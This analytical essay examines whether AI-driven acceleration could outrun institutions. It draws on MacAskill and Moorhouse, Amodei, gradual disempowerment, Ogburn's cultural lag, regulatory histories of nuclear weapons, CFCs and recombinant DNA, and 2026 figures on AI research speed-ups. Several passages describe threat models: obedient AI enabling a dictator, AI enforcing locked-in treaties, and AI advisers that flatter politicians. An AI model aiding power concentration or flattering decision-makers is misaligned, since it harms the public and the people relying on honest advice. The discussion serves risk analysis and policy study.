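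Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier decision. Faster technology would have shortened the parts of the crisis that depended on machines and construction, such as the time until the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire. But it would not in itself have imposed a 24-hour deadline, because President Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have thought at the usual speed.

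If every process, including thought and elections, ran ten times faster, history would follow the same course with earlier dates. For example, Sagan counted 38 years between the invention of nuclear weapons and an understanding of their effect on the whole planet. That gap would shrink to less than four years.

Acceleration is more dangerous when it is uneven, with technology speeding up more than people's ability to understand it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology developing at its historical pace from 1925 to 2025 while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

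Institutions have timetables that are just as hard to compress. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. If technology changed ten times as fast as it does today, a delay that long would span what is now nearly ten months' worth of change.

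MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Self-spreading vaccines would therefore be designed faster than they could be tested, and a government facing an epidemic would be tempted to use an untested one.

### How progress could backfire without hostile AI

Progress that helps medicine can also help people make weapons. Cheaper gene synthesis, for example, helps researchers develop treatments but also reduces the skill and money needed to make a dangerous virus. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that the need for skill has protected people so far. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined biologist with a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands usually lacks the training. An AI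 that explained every step would give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint. Other safeguards are weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Amodei thinks the best objection to this argument is that a biological attack may not appeal to many violent people. It might take months of patient work, could infect the attacker and doesn't suit the military fantasies many of them have. He would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious over a few years and millions of potential attackers.

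A defensive invention could draw governments into war. If AI research gave one country a missile defence that worked, that country could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival would have a reason to attack before the defence was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Military AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. The paper reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. But a government that fears a first strike can be quick to fire even if its fear is unfounded.

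AI could concentrate power by making armies and civil services more efficient. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If obedient AI systems did their work, a dictator would no longer need their loyalty. This could happen without any AI breaking a promise, because the AI may have made its promises to the dictator.

Fast growth could also make power more unequal between countries. If one of two similar economies is a year ahead, it is 3% larger when both grow by 3% a year, but twice as large when both double every year.

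Concentrated power could then become permanent. Human regimes change partly because their supporters die or lose faith, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI supporters could keep the same values indefinitely. Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. Two countries might have AI systems enforce a treaty, later regret the treaty and find that neither can leave. The harm would then come from the AI systems keeping the agreement. Faster technological change may force governments to write such treaties sooner, when they know less about the world the treaties will govern.

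Faster growth also increases the economic loss from caution. Suppose safety rules reduce a country's growth from 3% to 2% a year. After ten years, its economy is about 9% smaller than that of a rival without the rules, which a government might be able to defend to voters. If the rules reduce growth from 30% to 20%, the rival's economy is more than twice as large after ten years. The cautious country then has a strong reason to drop its rules, even if both countries would prefer that both had them.

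AI could also damage the public knowledge that people need to make good decisions. If AI makes persuasive arguments very easy to produce, anyone can flood a debate with them. Some people will believe falsehoods, while others will stop trusting arguments altogether and ignore even correct warnings. A minister deciding whether to release a vaccine might receive one accurate report and fifty polished, misleading ones, and choose whichever she likes best. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, because it can also check facts and make forecasts.

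They think a technology explosion would significantly raise the *yearly* risk of global catastrophe for many years. They still decline to say that faster progress is worse overall, which is consistent because there would also be fewer dangerous years. They also note that richer societies seem to invest more in safety and fight fewer wars, and that the last century, despite its tragedies, left people richer and freer.

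### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their future without a war, a coup or an epidemic. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human participation. In the United States, payments for labour are about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Governments that depend on workers' taxes have a reason to listen to workers.

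Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, and no AI plots against humans or breaks an agreement. Companies that keep human workers still lose business to companies that replace them. As people earn a smaller share of income, companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to turn laws and public opinion in favor of more AI, which makes them even richer.

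Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. If people's consumption starts at 70% of the economy and doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, its share falls to 1.4%. People live better than before but have little influence over what the economy produces, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

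Kulveit and colleagues think incremental AI progress would be enough to cause the gradual disempowerment of humans, so slower progress would give people more time to respond but would not remove the pressure towards it. A contract with AI might increase that pressure. If AI systems could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they could accumulate wealth as humans lost economic influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that giving AI systems more freedoms might speed up disempowerment.

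Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the ways people might organise, resist and change course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the danger and stop it, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken resistance. That is plausible but doesn't prove that the companies would win. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

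### Which problems can wait for superintelligent AI

One might hope to leave all these problems to AI, because a hostile superintelligent AI would make them irrelevant and a friendly one could solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. People gain little by searching for drugs themselves if AI will soon do it much faster. Nanotechnology and ways of reshaping human preferences will probably come late, when people have better advice about how to handle them. Governments can also postpone some problems, for example by agreeing not to send probes to other stars until AI has helped them work out who should own what the probes find.

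Other problems will arise before AI can help. A general might use moderately capable AI to seize power. A later, wiser AI could perhaps restore democracy, but the general would control it and would not ask it to. AI might also become able to mislead voters before it can help governments deal with the deception.

Some solutions take years however good the advice is, because governments negotiate treaties slowly, officials serve fixed terms and people need time to learn. If countries need three years to agree that none of them may release a self-spreading vaccine without its neighbours' consent, they have to start negotiating at least three years before the first such vaccine is ready. A superintelligent adviser that became available only in the last month might improve the agreement's wording, but not much else.

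Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Before the race to superintelligence is over, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both would gain from promising that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. AI might eventually be able to enforce such agreements, but perhaps not until the winner is clear. The two governments might therefore have to sign before either can be sure the other will comply.

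Good advice also doesn't help leaders who can't get it or don't want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and might choose AI systems that flatter them. In the vaccine story, a more intelligent AI might have written a clearer warning, but politicians would still have faced an election that autumn.

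For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to begin the slow work of reforming institutions now.

### Amodei on the indirect effects of progress

Amodei's January 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether human social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

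Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that suddenly appears in about 2027. Its citizens might turn against the rest of the world, terrorists might hire them, or a dictator might control them. Even a peaceful country of geniuses might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. For his last category of risk, indirect effects, Amodei assumes that people have dealt with all these dangers and must then cope with a century of progress in a decade. This is very close to the danger that could remain under a contract with AI.

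His first example is rapid progress in biology. Scientists might greatly lengthen human life or raise human intelligence, but accidentally also make people less stable or more eager for power. His second is that AI might change daily life in unhealthy ways through ordinary business, with people's apparent consent. People might become addicted to AI companions, or let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment. Finally, people might struggle to find a purpose when AI does everything better than they do.

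Speed matters most in the first example, because a treatment might take years to show its effects on character, and millions of people might have had it by then. It matters less for finding a purpose, because people will need something to do whether jobs disappear over five years or fifty. Fifty years would, however, let many workers reach retirement first.

Amodei hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent these problems, but admits that this may not work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. For indirect effects, however, the essay's only general remedy is to rely on AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will work for some problems but not others.

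Quartz points out that the essay also promotes Anthropic as the company that worries about the risks. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his forecasts of rapid progress against other evidence, but it is less relevant to whether rapid progress would have the effects he describes. He accepts in a footnote that many social consequences may arrive a few years after the technology.

### Bottlenecks

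Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a much longer delay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. According to a summary on an Aalborg University course page, they conclude that change will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions can keep AI under human control.

Their argument separates the invention of an AI method from the development of products, early adoption and the later adaptation of society. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, says that buying more chips can't speed up the slow, messy changes people and organisations must make.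 One critical reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, titled *AI is not normal technology*, concedes that adoption is slow, especially where safety is critical, but disputes whether something that may transform human life so deeply should count as normal.

Slow adoption gives more protection against some dangers than others. AI can't cause mass unemployment until many employers use it. But a dangerous virus or a self-spreading vaccine could come from a single laboratory and spread without anyone else adopting it. Defences often need wide adoption. The germ-killing ultraviolet lamps that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, for example, help only in buildings where people install them. If invention speeds up and adoption does not, some dangers may arrive well before the defences against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore more reassuring about unemployment than about biological dangers,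 though making a virus still takes equipment and practical skill.

Cunningham and colleagues consider how AI research itself might slow for lack of chips to run experiments, good data or human judgement about which ideas to try. They also explain why automating part of a process may help only briefly. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing power and AI cuts one step's use to zero, the total falls by only half. After that, progress stalls until AI improves the other step.

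Similar reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, five to discover and five to test. If AI can discover it in a day, testing still takes five years, so the drug arrives twice as fast rather than ten times as fast. Getting it within a year would require cutting the testing. A bottleneck may therefore slow progress, or people may rush ahead by skipping it.

Waiting for tests delays inventions but does not necessarily limit their number. If AI discovers a thousand drugs at once, and there are enough laboratories and volunteers, researchers can test them all at the same time, and a thousand drugs arrive together after five years. Testing slows progress more when each invention depends on the results of the last one, or when there are too few laboratories.

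Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that algorithms have improved mostly in ways that help large training runs. This may be because developers expected training runs to keep growing, or because better algorithms are of limited use without more computing power. The second explanation would weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing but algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient over the next decade. If algorithms stopped improving too, AI's research effort would grow only as fast as the computing power available to run it, or about 1,000-fold in the decade. That is roughly enough for a century of progress in their simple model, but only a tenth of what they think is necessary after allowing for slow experiments. Even so, progress could speed up enough to satisfy premise 1.

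### What scenarios can and cannot establish

Scenarios can show how a disaster might happen without hostile AI and which steps would have to come first. They can also reveal problems of timing, such as a treaty that takes longer to negotiate than a vaccine takes to invent. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is.

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, but also makes it less probable. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened, the chance of all five is only 33%. But there may be many routes to disaster. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not give probabilities for the steps in their accounts of how progress could backfire, so nobody can use them to calculate the overall risk.

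A scenario about a fast decade also can't show that slower progress would be safer. A fair comparison would require an equally detailed scenario of the slow century, including a hundred years of living with nuclear weapons and the deaths from diseases that faster research might have cured.

Many important events will not appear in any scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that even a careful forecaster in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main developments of the next century. Much shorter periods are also hard to forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

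Institutions are particularly hard to predict. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse come closer to the opposite simplification, because institutions in their thought experiments work at their old pace while everything else speeds up. Real institutions sometimes change quickly in an emergency, and premise 2 depends on how often and how well they do this.

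Scenarios can also influence the events they describe. Jedlička compares the effect to a bank run, in which customers who expect a healthy bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Rendall and colleagues report that many Americans already speak of an AI race with China, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the American government believes that whoever reaches it first will dominate the world, it has a reason to hurry, and China then has a reason to do the same. But a warning can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a government that reads about self-spreading vaccines might pass a law on them before any are ready to sell.

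## Historical cases of technology arriving before its rules

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed a general explanation of why technology sometimes arrives before its rules. His *cultural lag hypothesis* holds that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. An invention usually changes material conditions first. The laws, customs and beliefs that people use to cope with those conditions change later, and until then they fit the new conditions badly.

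### Ogburn's injured workers

Ogburn tested the hypothesis on industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, serious accidents were rare, and it seemed reasonable to make an injured worker sue whoever had been negligent. Railways and factories made accidents common, but workers still had to sue. From 1841, American courts also allowed employers three very effective defences. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake.

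Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with nearly automatic payments. Ogburn judged that the country needed such laws by some time between 1850 and 1870. No general state law was in force before 1910, but by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one. Ogburn dated the end of the lag to 1915, making it about half a century long. Applying later accident rates to earlier years, he estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910. Compensation laws would not have saved most of them, but Ogburn thought they would have saved some, because employers who have to pay for accidents try harder to prevent them.

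The American delay was almost entirely political, since the danger of the machines was well known. Germany had similar factories and passed a workers' compensation law in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. Judges struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional.

Ogburn also theorized that invention accelerates. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of his work, he compared its growth to compound interest because inventors make new things by combining old ones. He thought lags had hardly mattered in early societies, where little changed. His remedy was "social invention", which for him included patent laws, passports, the League of Nations and basketball. In 1933, a presidential research committee he directed recommended that the country slow changes that came too fast and speed up those that lagged.

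### Objections to the idea of a lag

Ogburn admitted that lags were hard to measure. Adjustment is a matter of degree, and many changes are too gradual to have a clear date. In his own example, the lag is 65 years if it runs from 1850 to 1915, but only 40 if it runs from 1870 to the first lasting state laws.

An American factory owner in 1880 might have said the law didn't lag behind technology, because the law of negligence was working well. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective, and it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

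In the master's thesis *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne (2023) goes further and calls the hypothesis unmeasurable and unfalsifiable. A late law confirms it, and supporters can explain an early one as the result of unusually good planning. Brinkman and Brinkman, two economists who defend the concept, quote a similar complaint that a theory with lags fits almost any set of facts.

Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* objects to the idea that culture trails behind technology. Historians such as Max Weber and Lynn White argued that cultural changes in Europe came before modern technology and helped to produce it. A mismatch between the two also doesn't prove that the slower one should speed up, since people might reasonably decide to slow the technology down instead.

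These objections weaken Ogburn's general law more than they weaken a simple comparison of dates, which needs no theory of culture. But the comparison's results depend on which warning and which rule one counts.

### Nuclear weapons, CFCs and recombinant DNA

For each technology in the table, the delay runs from when scientists first warned a government, a scientific body or the public until the first broad rule that bound most of those it was meant to restrain.

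| Technology | First warning | Broad binding rule | Lag | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939, letter to President Roosevelt | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | 29 years | Between about 110,000 and 210,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and fallout from tests |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, paper in *Nature* | 1987, Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | 13 years | A hole in the ozone layer, and part of an expected total of thousands of extra skin cancers |
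| Recombinant DNA | 1973, letter to the US National Academy of Sciences | 1976, guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health | 3 years | None known |

The warning about nuclear weapons led to a bomb before it led to any rules. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard told Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, in a letter quoted in California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering*. They feared that Germany would build such a bomb, so the natural response was to build one first. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a few physicists asked their colleagues that same year to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use, but a team in Paris published anyway.

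In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. A 1963 treaty banned most kinds of nuclear test, though not underground ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the five that already had them promised only to negotiate about giving them up. The treaty probably helped limit the spread of these weapons. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, so even if the treaty was an adequate rule against the spread of nuclear weapons, it was not an adequate rule against nuclear war.

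The ozone case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator gases whose dates Sagan collected. They were also common in spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes much less steady progress than the table suggests. Within about a year of the 1974 warning, Oregon had banned CFCs in spray cans and a major American manufacturer had announced it would stop using them. Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 its estimate was between 2% and 4%. Pressure for new rules faded, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped funding research on substitutes.

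British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to halve production of CFCs by 2000, although scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came within months of the signing, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. The chemicals already in the air will take decades to disappear. Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* puts the ozone layer's recovery at around the middle of this century.

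Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Berg paused the work. In 1973 other researchers put foreign genes into *E. coli* and found that the genes worked. That summer, scientists at a conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the danger.

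In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues called for a worldwide pause on the riskiest experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that every laboratory observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research could resume with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set a level of protection for each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For some experiments, they required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

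Other dates would change the ranking. If the lag is measured from the technology's arrival, the CFC lag is the longest, at nearly sixty years, and the nuclear lag shrinks to 23 years, because the warning came six years before the first bomb. If the lag is measured from the warning to the first binding rule of any kind, the CFC lag lasted one year, until Oregon's ban, and the nuclear lag lasted seven, until the 1946 law that gave the American government ownership of nuclear material. Each figure is correct for its choice of dates, as Ogburn's critics would have expected.

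### Why some rules came quickly

CFCs were easier to regulate partly because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the market, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. But only two countries had nuclear weapons in 1950, and they still could not agree on how to control them. The important difference was that DuPont could gain from a rule. CFCs had become barely profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a treaty promised DuPont a market for newer, more expensive chemicals that smaller rivals could not easily make. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also favoured established producers, since it let them keep their nuclear weapons while barring other members from acquiring any.

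DuPont expected substitutes for CFCs to cost five to ten times as much, but the gas was such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that customers would hardly notice. Chemists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, so regulators did not have to wait for an invention, but nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs remained legal. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons had no replacement as convenient, though an American promise to defend West Germany and Japan gave those two a partial substitute.

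Scholars disagree about whether visible harm was decisive. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that the image of a hole in the sky drew attention that a gradual decline could not have. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that newspapers published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments developed much of the policy framework. Both can be right, because the framework treaty of 1985 did not require anyone to cut production, and the cuts came after the hole was discovered. Visible harm may not be enough, as Hiroshima shows, and it may not be necessary either, since nobody had been hurt in the case of recombinant DNA.

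The biologists had other advantages. They were few enough to meet in one place, and laboratory workers were among the people most at risk. A pause delayed their work but did not threaten a large industry. Researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH grants, so Congress did not have to pass a law. Agreement was still difficult. According to the official *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*, many letters criticized the draft guidelines, most for being too lax and others for being too strict. The committee eventually voted on three versions item by item.

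Experience soon showed that the danger was minimal, so the case is good evidence that scientists can pause when they are worried, but weaker evidence that they could have contained a serious danger. The physicists of 1939 were also a small community with a shared fear, and their pause failed within months because they were afraid of what a rival would do.

### Whether AI-driven discoveries would be as easy to govern

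If a few companies own the AI systems that do most research, governments could regulate those companies much as they regulated CFC producers. But DuPont made the dangerous substance itself, whereas an AI company might supply only a design that many laboratories could use. DuPont was also looking for a way out of a declining business, and an AI company probably would not be.

Control through funding may be harder too. NIH guidelines applied to researchers who took NIH money, which in the mid-1970s meant nearly everyone in the field. Even then, the field was quickly becoming commercial. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. AI firms that sell their discoveries, like the maker of the self-spreading vaccine, would have no single public funder that could withhold money.

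AI could make substitutes easier to find, and weakened bacteria are an encouraging example of a protective invention that arrived in time. With CFCs, however, companies that found substitutes still had to test them, build factories and be sure of a market. AI might speed up the testing somewhat and the building a little, but only a rule or a change in prices could create the market.

Visible harm may come too late to serve as a warning. Asbestos and CFCs did their damage decades after people were first exposed, and a release that nobody can undo may do its damage all at once. Better forecasting would help if governments acted on forecasts. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 such histories, suggests that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information.

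A small community of experts is the condition that AI could change most. If AI lets people without training do dangerous experiments, 150 specialists at a meeting could no longer speak for everyone able to do them. But if a few kinds of honest AI system did most of the research and all agreed to a pause, they might keep it more reliably than people would. A contract with AI could then make another Asilomar easier to arrange, provided that customers could not turn to other systems.

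Earlier societies also had time to prepare. In 1933 Ogburn and a colleague estimated that the median invention took 33 years to go from first idea to commercial use. A 1937 government report he helped produce found such intervals long enough "to permit time for study and planning". If AI cut the interval to three years, even officials who worked as fast as the biologists of the 1970s would have no time to spare, and they might have dozens of technologies to consider at once.

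### Whether growth makes people more moral

The economist Benjamin Friedman draws a much more hopeful lesson from history. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he argues that when most people's living standards are rising, societies tend to become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against their neighbours. If they are clearly better off than they used to be, they worry less about staying ahead of others, so another group's progress seems less threatening. When incomes stagnate, comparison with neighbours matters more, and people become meaner.

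Friedman supports this mainly with the history of the United States and Western Europe. The American civil rights laws of the 1960s, for example, came during a long boom. He admits that the Depression of the 1930s is a large exception, because it made America more generous in many ways. If he is right in general, technological acceleration might speed up moral progress by making people richer, which would be a reason to doubt premise 2.

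Technology has also helped reformers directly. In 1788 British campaigners against the slave trade printed thousands of copies of a diagram showing how tightly traders could pack captives into a ship. From 1908 Lewis Hine photographed American children working in mills and mines. In 1963 television viewers saw police in Birmingham, Alabama, turn dogs and fire hoses on black demonstrators, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year.

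But technology doesn't seem to bring maturity with it, since similar technology often doesn't lead to similar reforms at similar times. Europe had printed books for more than three centuries before anyone printed the slave-ship diagram. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made slavery in the American South more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Hine's photographs helped to win a federal child labour law in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and Congress did not pass a lasting one until 1938. In each case, the technology's effect depended on what people wanted and which institutions they had.

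Growth and democracy may also rise together because something else causes both. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues confirmed that richer countries are more democratic on average. But the link disappeared when they allowed for lasting differences between countries, such as their histories. A country whose income rose was no more likely to become democratic as a result. They suggested that over the past 500 years some countries had taken a path that led to both wealth and democracy, and others a path that led to neither. This evidence concerns democracy, so Friedman could still be right about tolerance.

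Even if he is right, he does not show that moral change keeps pace with technology. His explanation requires most people's incomes to keep rising, which may not happen if AI replaces these people at work and AI's owners keep the proceeds. It also gives no reason to expect that growth of 20% a year would change attitudes ten times as fast as growth of 2%.

### What a few surviving cases can prove

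Three cases are far too few to separate the causes of a short lag. Four conditions, such as few producers or visible harm, can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The cases also differed in many other ways. For example, the Cold War was at its most dangerous during the nuclear lag and nearly over when the Montreal Protocol was signed.

The choice of cases affects the result even more. The average lag in the table is 15 years, but it would be 48 if asbestos replaced recombinant DNA. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. Historians of successful treaties tend to choose fast cases, while an agency collecting "late lessons" chooses slow ones. A fairer sample would start from a list compiled before anyone knew how the inventions on it would turn out, and would include false alarms and harmless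 inventions that never needed a rule.

Success can also be partly luck. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, one of the scientists who reported the ozone hole, credits "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the ozone problem. Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, pointed out that the chemical industry might have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, so this could have caused a catastrophic hole over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

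If a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write about it, so the historical record has a *survivor bias*. If a thousand planets each went through a nuclear standoff with a 50% chance of killing everyone there, about 500 would still have people, and every historian on them could truthfully write that nuclear weapons had never ended a civilisation on their planet. Historians would write the same on planets where the risk had been only 1%. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from their own survival, but it is clearly weaker evidence of safety than it feels.

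The bias matters much less for disasters that most people survive. If self-spreading vaccines had killed millions of people, historians would know. Near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, can also provide some evidence about dangers that nobody would survive to record. But this evidence is incomplete, because some of the nearest misses may have gone unnoticed.

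## Measurements of research speed and government response in 2025 and 2026

Ogburn had to estimate when American factories became dangerous enough to need new laws. The record for AI is better, because AI companies publish figures on their own research and governments date their rules. These figures and dates can be used to test premise 1, that AI is greatly speeding up research, and premise 2, that human institutions are not speeding up as much.

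### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies use AI heavily to build the next AI, so any acceleration in research should appear at those companies first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. In October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

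These rates may exaggerate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks they are given are easy, they succeed at 24% overall. If researchers learn to hand over more easy tasks, so that half are easy, the rate rises to 45% even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates do vary widely by kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

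OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much the agents were worth to them. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). If all colleagues contribute equally, six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind one of the company's main 2026 models, they credited those ideas to people.

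An increase in output may not speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company studying internal data.

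Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rise in scores since October 2025 with the earlier rise. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

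Other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. There was no way to compare Anthropic's progress with a year of work without AI. The tests also cover clearly specified tasks, whereas much of research is deciding what to try. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but removing the evidence leaves the public less able to judge how fast AI is advancing.

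Outsiders may also notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) The argument for a single jump fails once METR adds the models Anthropic has not released. Experts were surprised too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

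Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. According to an October article in Decrypt, the company's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reported that the share of DeepMind's code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Writing code faster speeds up research only until some other step holds it up.

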